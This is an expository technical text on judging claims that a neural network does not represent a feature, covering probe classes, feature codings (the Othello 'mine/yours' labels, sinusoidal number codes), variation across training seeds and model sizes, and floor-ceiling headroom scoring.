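# Testing whether a neural network fails to represent a feature: random seeds, training budgets, model sizes and statistics

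## Stating what is claimed to be absent, and from what

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the numbers a layer produces for an input are the network's representation of that input at that layer. Researchers often want to know whether a representation contains some feature of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment. They usually test this by training a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from the representation, without changing the network itself. If the probe predicts well, they conclude that the representation contains the feature, and if it predicts badly, they often conclude that the feature is missing. The second conclusion, a negative result, is much harder to justify. The probe may be too weak, or there may be too few labelled examples to train it. The network may also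 be too small or have stopped training too early, and another copy trained from different random starting weights might have learned the feature.

Researchers can't test the claim that a network fails to represent a feature until they state it precisely. For example, "The network does not encode grammatical number" leaves open what "encode" means and whether "the network" refers to one set of trained weights or to every network that the same training procedure could produce.

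### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google that learned to fill in hidden words. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb must be "goes" because "boy" is singular, even though the nearer noun is plural. The researchers hid the verb, ran BERT on the sentence and took the vector of 768 numbers that BERT computed at the verb's position at a given layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

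```
p(singular | r) = σ(θ·r + b)
```

Here r is the vector, θ holds the 768 weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe sets θ and b. A nonlinear probe has at least one more layer between the vector and the answer, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can, such as whether two of the numbers have the same sign. The held-out score is the probe's score on sentences that were not used to train it.

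Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of visible nouns and verbs at every layer. For hidden verbs, it removed none at layer 0 (the word vectors before any context enters), but the amount rose steadily to nearly all by the middle layers. Even in this easy case, whether number appears absent depends on the layer and the position in the sentence.

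The result could also depend on which BERT is tested. A random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, usually determines both the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. The probe has its own seed, called the probe seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERTs that differ only in their seeds. For each of five of these, they also released 28 earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training.

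Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's score as a function of four things: the probe, the probe's labelled data, the network, and the network's training data. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the claim that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A usable negative claim might therefore be that no linear probe, applied at layer 3 of this checkpoint and at the position of the hidden verb, predicts grammatical number on these Wikipedia sentences better than guessing.

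### Three meanings of "does not encode"

The phrase can mean any of the following:

- The representation carries no information about the feature at all.
- It carries no information that a stated class of probes, such as linear probes, can extract.
- It carries no information that the network uses in producing its output.

Early probing papers used these claims interchangeably. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as writing that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Belinkov also quotes Adi and colleagues, who drew the same conclusion and then softened it to "not encoded in a useful way". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough.

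#### No information at all

In information theory, a representation R carries "no information at all" about grammatical number N if their mutual information, I(N; R) = H(N) − H(N | R), is zero. The entropy H(N) measures the uncertainty about number before seeing R, and is one bit if singular and plural are equally common. H(N | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.

The data-processing inequality limits what any computation can do to this quantity. For every function c,

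```
I(N; R) ≥ I(N; c(R))
```

Processing can lose information about number but cannot add any, so a representation R computed from a sentence S holds at most as much of it as S does: I(N; S) ≥ I(N; R). If the computation can be undone, the inequality also holds in reverse, and the two quantities are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to BERT. If no two sentences ever produce the same vector, it follows without running any probe that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original text.

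For one large family of models the assumption is now a theorem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, give different prompts different final-position vectors with probability one. This holds at random initialization and after any finite number of ordinary training steps, provided that the network's components are smooth functions. Exceptions take deliberate choices, such as giving two words the same embedding or rounding the weights coarsely. Billions of comparisons across six language models turned up no collision. (BERT processes text in both directions, so the theorem does not cover it, and the argument there still rests on the assumption.)

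Where the input determines the feature, the claim that a network has "no information at all" about it is nearly always false, even for an untrained network. The exceptions come from the architecture. BERT's layer-0 vector for a masked verb is identical in every sentence, so it carries no information about whether the verb is singular or plural. In a left-to-right model, the vector at a given word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so it can reflect later words only to the extent that these predict them. In both cases the architecture establishes the absence, and a probe adds no evidence.

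A probe cannot establish that a representation R holds no information about number, N. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's expected log loss equals the true remaining uncertainty, H(N | R), plus an error term that is never negative. Subtracting the loss from H(N) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between N and R. If H(N) is one bit and the expected loss is 0.95 bits, the representation holds at least 0.05 bits about number and may hold the full bit. A better probe can raise the lower bound, but no probe score sets an upper limit.

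Wrong answers from the network do not prove that a feature is absent any more than a failed probe does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the inequality to the step from a model's final vector to its scores for each candidate answer, and then to the step from those scores to the answer. For example, suppose a label Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives the first answer a score of 0 and the second a score of Z − 2. The model always chooses the first answer and is wrong half the time, yet Z can be recovered exactly from the second score.

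#### No information that these probes can extract

An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans and is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define a quantity that depends on who is reading. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all linear probes. The usable information, or V-information, from R to N is

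```
I_V(R → N) = H_V(N) − H_V(N | R)

H_V(N)     = lowest average of −log q(N)      for q in V, without access to R
H_V(N | R) = lowest average of −log q(N | R)  for q in V, with access to R
```

The first term is the lowest loss the class can reach without the representation, and the second is the lowest it can reach with the representation. The difference is zero when R and N are independent. It is never negative, as long as V allows a predictor to ignore its input. When V contains every possible predictor, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information.

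V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, creates no new mutual information but a great deal of usable information. Xu and colleagues view the layers of a neural network similarly, as reworking the input until simple predictors can read it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the same gap between present and usable information in language models, where the hidden vectors are consistent with only one input text but that text is hard to compute efficiently.

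This is the meaning closest to what a failed probe tests, but the formula takes the best probe in the class over the whole distribution of inputs, while an experiment uses whichever probe the training procedure found and grades it on a finite sample. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give three readings of a null result: the signal may be missing from the representation, the probe may be unable to read a signal that is there, or the experiment may have too few examples to reveal it. Their audit of a benchmark on drone intentions is an example of the third. The best correlation that their multi-feature probes reached was 0.08, but the smallest that the design could detect with 80% probability was 0.599, so the result doesn't establish whether the representation contains the signal.

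#### No information that the network uses

Su and Zhang define a network as using a feature if forcing the feature to a different value changes the distribution of the network's outputs. They give a counterexample to the idea that a network must use any information that can be read from its representation. In it, the representation consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier's output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly even though M has no effect on the output.

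Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT uses grammatical number by removing it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on from every vector, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover number. Then they checked whether BERT still chose the right verb form. Deleting number from the subject noun's vectors hurt BERT only up to layer 8, and deleting it from the masked verb's vectors hurt only after layer 9, which is consistent with number moving from the noun to the verb between those layers. Deleting the noun's number directions from the verb's vectors had little effect, so BERT encodes number in different directions for the noun and the verb. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that earlier work with the same removal technique found that a feature's probe score need not correlate with its importance for the task.

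A failed linear probe does not rule out that a network uses a feature. Lasri and colleagues call extractability a necessary condition for use and cite the data-processing inequality. This holds for unrestricted information, since a network cannot use what its representation lacks, but not for linear probes, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe misses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that in 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, adding a vector to the network's internal state steered its behaviour although linear decoders could not recover the answer from that state. A two-layer nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, and every decoder failed in the other five. Steering is weaker evidence than removal, since it shows that a network responds to an added vector but not whether it was using anything already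 there. Even so, a claim of non-use needs support from an intervention, which a low probe score cannot replace.

### Four scopes of claim

The other part of the claim is what the feature is absent from. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it, and point out that most published results on BERT concern a single artifact. For negative results, it helps to split the procedure into a training recipe, which is the architecture, data, objective and hyperparameters that a set of runs shares, and a training budget, which is the number of steps and the amount of data.

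| The feature is absent from | What a study has to vary |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint | The probe's seed, its training data and the test items |
| This training recipe, at its usual budget | All of the above, and the seed of the training run |
| This recipe at any budget | All of the above, and the length of training and amount of data |
| This architecture at any size | All of the above, and model size, training data, objective and hyperparameters |

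van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, show why each row needs its own evidence. They assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run, and trained probes for seven linguistic features. Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. A probe at step 512 could thus have given a true negative for that checkpoint and a false one for the recipe. Scores also rose with model size, while differences between seeds were small. That last finding covers seven common features and need not hold for rarer ones. Even here two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, stood apart from their siblings; the measure in that comparison was accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, which is behaviour and not a probe score.

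A claim that a feature is absent at any training budget or any model size includes cases that nobody has run. A study can support such a claim over the range it covers, but beyond that it needs an argument about the trend. Lee and colleagues add that the population keeps changing, because each new model brings a new space of representations, and evidence from one model does not automatically transfer to the next. Claims about architectures have a further problem. Belinkov notes that published models usually differ in training data as well as design, so comparing them cannot show which of the two caused a difference in results.

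A claim about more than a single checkpoint also needs a quantifier. One run that learned the feature refutes "this recipe never produces it" but not "this recipe rarely produces it." The average over runs can be low even if a few runs learned the feature well.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs | Narrowest claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The starting point of a training run | This training recipe |
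| Data order | The sequence of training examples | This training recipe |
| Numerical environment | Rounding in hardware and software | This training recipe |
| Probe seed | The probe's starting weights and data order | This checkpoint |
| Probe data | The labelled examples that train the probe | This checkpoint |
| Test items | The examples that grade the probe | This checkpoint |

Each source also affects all claims wider than the one listed for it. Rounding matters mainly in training, but it can also slightly change a fixed checkpoint's activations. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) adds to this list random changes to the training examples, random elements inside the model and the search for hyperparameters. It recommends randomizing as many sources as possible.

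The best measurements of how much each source of randomness in training matters use loss and accuracy rather than probes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models per condition. The standard deviation of their loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found a similar pattern in test accuracy, where varying one source of randomness produced as much variance after full training as varying three together. The effects of the sources overlap rather than add up, so fixing one source does little to make runs alike.

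How much the numerical environment matters is less settled. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so only rounding differed. The standard deviation of its image-quality score was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds changed. But *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* found that, in short training runs, slightly changing a single initial weight produced networks whose predictions differed about 7% of the time, so very small disturbances can grow. Either way, repeating a run with the same seed is a poor substitute for using a new seed.

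The most common mistake with probes is to count probe seeds as training runs. Training twenty probes on one checkpoint gives a firmer estimate for that checkpoint but no information about models from other training runs. The choice of probe data also deserves more attention than it gets. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether language models had benchmark questions in their training data, and corrected each result with a baseline estimated from one split of the data. When re-estimated on other splits, the baseline varied more than the null distribution used in the significance test. Including that variation raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

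### How much a failed probe is worth

Philosophers and practitioners disagree about how strongly failed probes support a claim of absence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, grants that one probe's failure is poor evidence of absence, but holds that if all attempted probes fail, "we gain strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is not there. Braun holds that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that a linear probe cannot decode the property at the chosen point in the network.

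Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "encode". Yetman defines information as mutual information, and on that definition the conclusion is too strong, because mutual information is almost never zero, regardless of the probe results. The conclusion is much more plausible as a claim about what many kinds of probes can extract. Braun's statement is hard to fault because it covers only one class of probes at one place.

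The remaining question is how likely the probes were to find the feature if it was present. If a probe detects a feature in 80 of 100 networks that carry it, and wrongly reports it in 5 of 100 that do not, then a failure to detect it is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely when the feature is absent as when it is present. If the probe detects the feature in only 10 of 100 networks that carry it, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and a failure provides almost no evidence that the feature is absent.

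Repetition helps only if the probes can fail for different reasons. Three independent failures of the better probe would give a combined ratio of about 107. Three linear probes with different seeds would give a much lower ratio, because they would all miss a feature stored in nonlinear form. They would also all fail if the feature were badly described, as happened with a model trained on the board game Othello. Yetman therefore recommends probes from several model families. The case for absence gets stronger as the probe families, layers and ways of labelling the feature become more varied, provided each probe had a real chance of finding the feature.

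## Choosing the probe and the way the feature is written down

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose what kind of probe to use and how to write down the feature it will predict. In a board game, for example, the labels for a piece could be "black" and "white", or they could be "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent". A bad choice of probe or labels can make the probe miss a feature that the network represents well. Training more networks from new seeds doesn't help, because the same probe with the same labels will tend to fail on all of them.

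### Othello: one network, two sets of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and Black moves first. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games to predict the next move. The network was given lists of moves, but not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

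To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

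Using only linear probes would have produced a convincing false negative. The result would even have replicated on a second network, trained on championship games between human players, where the linear probes got at least 23.6% of squares wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. Using the network that Li and colleagues had released, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% when the labels were colours.

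The first two moves of a game show why this matters. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays C5, which flips D5, and White replies with E6, which flips E5. Neither move changes the black disc on D4 or the white disc on E4, but their relative labels swap:

| | Player to move | D4 (black) | E4 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | White | yours | mine |
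| After White plays E6 | Black | mine | yours |

Now suppose the network stores two numbers: m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and p, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m and p have the same sign. For any one square, all four combinations turn up over many games, so a linear probe for colour would need weights a, b and c such that

```
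black:   a + b + c > 0     and   −a − b + c > 0
white:   a − b + c < 0     and   −a + b + c < 0
```

Adding the two conditions for black gives 2c > 0, and adding the two for white gives 2c < 0, so no such weights exist. The nonlinear probe could learn the colour labels because its hidden layer can compare the signs. The linear probe could still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which is partly why it reached 75%.

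The relative labels also suit the network's task, because the rules are the same for both players and the legal moves depend on whose disc is where, not on its colour. To check that the network uses this coding, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations, for example to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine". They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

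*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same released network, using 1,000 new random games. The last column below gives the accuracy of a predictor that has no access to the network. It uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores all flips.

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Disc placement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.745 | 0.892 | 0.80 |
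| Mine, yours, empty | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.81 |

The new labels were little or no easier to guess than the old ones, since disc placement alone predicts both sets about equally well (last column). The linear probe for colours scores 0.745, which is worse than this simple predictor, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips.

The nonlinear probe's score for colours is also lower here than the 98% Li and colleagues found. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used. That was enough for a linear probe to reach 0.986 with the relative labels. To predict colours, the nonlinear probe has to learn how to compare signs, and it probably needed more examples to do so. Unsuitable labels can therefore cause a false negative even when the probe is flexible enough in principle.

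### Numbers: a straight line or a set of clocks

Language models sometimes get arithmetic wrong, and one explanation was that their hidden states represent numbers imprecisely. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes to estimate the logarithm of a number from a model's hidden states. The estimates correlated with the true values but rarely gave the exact number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, suspected that the errors came from the probes.

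They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In all of these, each whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Kadlčík and colleagues tried to recover the number n from its embedding x with four probes:

```
linear:       n ≈ a·x + b
log-linear:   n ≈ exp(a·x + b) − 1
binary:       n = the candidate with the highest score
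sinusoidal:   n = the candidate with the highest score

score(n) = (W_out s_n) · (W_in x)
```

The first two probes each output a number, which is rounded to the nearest whole number. The other two compare the embedding with a fixed code s_n for each candidate number n from 0 to 999, and only the matrices W_in and W_out are trained. In the binary probe, s_n is n written in binary. In the sinusoidal probe, it is a list of sines and cosines of n at different frequencies.

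The sinusoidal code works like a set of clocks. On a clock with ten marks, the hand points to the same mark for 7, 17 and 27, so its position gives the last digit. A clock with 100 marks narrows the number down further, and a few clocks with different periods identify it exactly. In both code-based probes, the score is a linear function of the embedding, so the sinusoidal probe differs from the binary one mainly in how the number is encoded.

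Each model has only one embedding per number, so a probe trained on the embedding of 42 could memorize it. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore split the numbers into 20 groups and tested each probe on numbers missing from its training data. The probe had to choose among all the candidates, including those it had not been trained on. As controls, they ran the probes on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Accuracy was zero in both cases, so the probes could not produce the right answers from the sine waves alone.

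On the real embeddings, the sinusoidal probe consistently beat the other three and was close to perfect for most models. For the smallest Llama 3 model, it misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern better, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is a small experiment, but it suggests that the model uses the pattern.

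The same information can be easy to read in one coding and unreadable in another, and neither coding is always the right one. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the representation is a single number, n itself, for n from 0 to 999. A linear probe can read the value perfectly. But a linear classifier for the last digit can divide the number line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten digits about equally often. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. A researcher who tested only for the last digit would report that this representation lacks it.

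General-purpose tools can give the same kind of false negative. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by much of the same group, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied long numbers that a model splits into several tokens. From the vector at the last token, a sinusoidal probe recovered the preceding piece of the number with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, which translates a model's intermediate vectors into word predictions, recovered pieces from at most two tokens back, and only about half the time.

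The follow-up also found a flaw in its own probe. When the researchers used an improved version of the sinusoidal probe to identify days of the week and months, all its errors were on the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, so they came from each item's position in the labels and not from how the models represent Monday or January. Reordering or renumbering the labels takes very little work and can expose this kind of problem in other studies.

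#### The exception: OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the usual wave pattern. Yet this model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, and it could not calculate this well if its embeddings failed to distinguish the numbers. The embeddings may encode numbers in a way that nobody has probed for, or later layers may turn them into a more familiar form.

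The result still seems unexplained. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, and none of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed is from the OLMo 2 family. For now, the only negative claim we can support is that these four probes do not recover number values well from this model's input embeddings.

### Superposition

A linear probe can fail even when the labels are right and the network stores the feature linearly. In superposition, a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. Each active feature adds its own vector to the representation, but the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere.

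The smallest example has two features, z₁ and z₂, each either 0 or 1, that share a single number:

```
y = z₁ + 2z₂
```

The four combinations of the two features give y the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so y determines both features. z₁ is on when y is 1 or 3 and off when y is 0 or 2. A nonlinear probe can classify z₁ correctly in all four cases, but a linear probe on one number can only apply a threshold, so its best accuracy is 75% if the four combinations are equally common.

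The probe's training data can hide this problem. If z₂ is always off in the training data, a threshold of 0.5 on y identifies z₁ perfectly. When z₂ is on and z₁ is off, y is 2 and the probe wrongly reports that z₁ is on. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear probes can fail in this way when features appear in new combinations. In the paper's simulations, a method that was given the true feature vectors and searched for a small set of active features recovered those features almost perfectly, so the information was still there.

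Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate how much room a linear probe needs. With d features, of which at most k are active at once, the required number of dimensions grows roughly as follows:

```
nonlinear recovery:   k · log(d/k)
linear recovery:      (k² / log k) · log(d/k)
```

By this calculation, recovering a million features with 100 active at once requires about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical transformer has a few thousand dimensions (4,096, for example), which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

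These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. They also apply to recovering all the features together, so a single common feature may still have a direction that a linear probe can read. Superposition is a good reason to try a nonlinear probe after a linear one fails, but it isn't evidence that the network represents the feature.

### The order in which to widen the search

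A researcher who looks for a feature in many ways can go wrong in two directions. Stopping at the first failure risks a false negative, and continuing until something works risks a false positive. To avoid both, the researcher should list the layers, token positions, codings and probe classes before seeing any results, and then go through them in a fixed order. A sensible order starts with changes that do not make the probe more powerful, since success is easiest to interpret there:

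1. **Layers and token positions**, with a linear probe and the original labels. The results for grammatical number in BERT depended on both. In Levy and Geva (2024), *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, clock-like probes for each digit did poorly in the first three layers of the models, but recovered every number in the validation set at the best layer of Mistral 7B.
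2. **Codings of the feature**, still with a linear probe. In the Othello network, changing the layer moved the linear probe's accuracy for colours by less than one percentage point after the first layer, while changing the labels raised it by more than twenty.
3. **A small nonlinear probe**, such as one with a single hidden layer, at every layer and position and with every coding on the list. This covers features in superposition and codings that are close to the right one but not quite right.
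4. **Larger nonlinear probes**, for as long as comparisons with an untrained network show that their success would mean something.

The list of codings takes the most thought. For a feature that involves people or players, it should include labels relative to whoever is speaking or moving, as well as absolute ones. For a quantity, it should include the value, its logarithm, its digits and a sinusoidal code. It also helps to ask which form of the feature would be most useful for the network's task. For Othello, this would have suggested "mine" and "yours".

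Some codings change which feature the probe tests for. "Mine" and "yours" count as a coding of disc colour because anyone who also knows whose turn it is can work out the colour. "Occupied" and "empty" lose the colour, so a probe that succeeds only with labels of this kind doesn't refute the claim that the network fails to represent colour.

A probe's results depend on the examples used to train it. Štefánik and colleagues trained some probes on numbers in arithmetic templates and others on numbers in ordinary text. The probes trained on ordinary text worked in both settings, but those trained on templates worked well only on templates. Someone who trained a probe on templates and tested it on news articles could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model doesn't represent numbers in ordinary text.

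Trying more combinations of settings makes a lucky result more likely. Twelve layers, two positions, three codings and two probe classes make 144 combinations. If each has a 5% chance of seeming to find an absent feature, about seven will seem to find it on average. The usual remedy is to pick the best combination on one set of data and score it once on another. Garg chose the layer and the type of probe on one set of games and reported accuracy on separate games.

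No list of codings is certain to include the right one. Kadlčík and colleagues knew from earlier work that number embeddings tend to follow waves, and they acknowledge that their method needs such prior knowledge. Researchers should therefore be free to add a coding after looking at the activations, as long as they report it as a later addition and test it on new data, ideally on a training run other than the one where they got the idea.

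Visible patterns in the activations are useful hints that a network represents a feature, but they can mislead. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one step at a time) on the same text. The number embeddings of both had strong periodic patterns, including one that repeats every ten numbers, which was stronger in the LSTM. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer but around 0 on the LSTM. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the probe could not pick out the differences between digits.

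### When a stronger probe learns the task itself

The standard objection to powerful probes is that they can learn the task themselves. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a large enough probe with enough data could compute the board from any representation that preserves the moves, even in an untrained network. A researcher who widened the search without limit would find nearly every feature in nearly every network.

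But this objection matters only when a wider search finds the feature, because the researcher then has to decide whether the network represents the feature or the probe learned to compute it. If a powerful probe with plenty of training data fails to find the feature, that is stronger evidence that the network doesn't represent it than a weaker probe's failure would be.

Testing the probe on an untrained network with the same architecture helps show whether the probe has learned the feature by itself. In the Othello study, moving from a linear to a nonlinear probe cut the lowest error rate from 20.4% to 1.7% on the trained network, but only from 26.7% to 25.4% on the untrained one. If the probe had learned the rules of Othello by itself, it should have done well on both. Training might still make the list of moves easier to read without producing a representation of the board, but the study's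 interventions provide separate evidence that the network represents the board and uses it. Control tasks, covered in the next section, are another check.

Using only linear probes, as some researchers do, doesn't completely solve the problem either. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated data with two underlying variables and passed the data through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, although the network had learned nothing. A linear probe's performance, like a nonlinear probe's, should therefore be compared with its performance on an untrained network.

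When to stop searching depends on the claim. To claim only that no linear probe can read the feature, the researcher can stop after the second step, once the linear probe has failed at every layer and position with every coding on the list. For a broader claim, the researcher should try stronger probes until making the probe more powerful helps as much on the untrained network as on the trained one. Beyond that point, finding the feature would be better evidence of the probe's power than of what the network represents.

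If the feature is found before then, the broad negative claim is false, but a narrower one may still be true. For example, linear probes read disc colour poorly from the Othello network, even though the network represents the board almost perfectly. If the feature is never found, the report should list every layer, position, coding and probe class in the search, because the negative result covers only those.

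## Checking that the probe could have found the feature

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only if it would probably have found the feature in a network that has it. Even a well-chosen probe with well-chosen labels will fail if the text contains too little information about the feature for any network to work it out, or so much that a simple word count does as well as the network. It will also fail if it has too few examples to learn from. Researchers can check for these problems on the network they already have before training another.

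### Floor, ceiling and headroom

When a probe predicts a quantity, researchers usually score it by R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Whether an R² of 0.40 is low depends on two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach without the representation, from simple inputs such as word counts or from an untrained network. The ceiling is the best score that the network's full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and Garg uses it to rescale the probe's score:

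```
U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. It is 0 when the probe matches the floor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. It can be negative, as for the linear probe for disc colour in Othello, which did worse than a predictor that ignored all flips. It can't exceed 1 if the ceiling is right, because processing the input can't add information about the feature.

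Neuroscientists use a similar ratio. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a brain response to a feature as the mutual information between the two, divided by the feature's entropy. This ratio reaches its maximum of 1 only when the response completely determines the feature. That maximum is too high a standard when the input leaves the feature uncertain, because a network could extract all the available information and still score low.

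#### A score that fell while the representation held up

Garg tested the formula on a task for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. The task was meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect, such as the effect of a drug. Each study i reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which is large for small or noisy studies. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that no study reports. The best weight for a study, and the total weight of all of them, are

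```
wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)
S  = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K
```

Garg trained small transformers, with up to about 794,000 parameters, to predict the average effect from the estimates and sampling variances. A network can weight the studies well only if it infers τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. A probe that predicts log S from the activations can show whether it does. The probe's floor is the best prediction of log S from the sampling variances alone, and its ceiling is the best prediction from the variances and estimates together.

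Garg then tested the largest network on smaller and noisier studies than those in its training data:

| | Training conditions | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, and the error in predicting the average effect rose 12 to 15 times in all but the smallest network. These changes don't show that the networks represented S poorly on the new data, because the highest achievable score fell too. When sampling noise is large, it causes most of the scatter in the estimates, so no method can learn much about τ² from them. The probe still achieved about four-fifths of the highest possible score.

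Subtracting a baseline from the score would not have prevented the mistake. Garg also tried conditional probing, which measures how much a probe improves when it gets the representation as well as the simple inputs. With linear predictors, this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain has to be divided by the headroom before it can be used to judge the network.

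A change in the floor can be just as misleading. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a measure that combines technical noise with real biological variation. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but technical noise alone was enough to score 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second, so the model did about equally well on both.

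#### When headroom is close to zero

Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The ceiling fell in the meta-analysis experiment. The floor rises when the feature stops depending on the thing that the network has to infer. Two pairs of studies show how this happens:

| Sampling variances | S if τ² = 0 | S if τ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

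For the first pair, nobody can predict S well without knowing τ². For the second pair, S is almost the same either way, so a predictor that has only the sampling variances is nearly perfect, and a network that infers τ² would get almost the same probe score as one that ignores it.

A failed probe is uninformative in both cases. Suppose the floor is 97% accuracy and the ceiling is 98%. Even a network that represents the feature as well as the input allows can beat the floor by only one percentage point. With 500 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 97% is about 0.8 points, so the experiment can barely distinguish that network from one that lacks the feature. U doesn't help, because a one-point error in the score changes U by 1.

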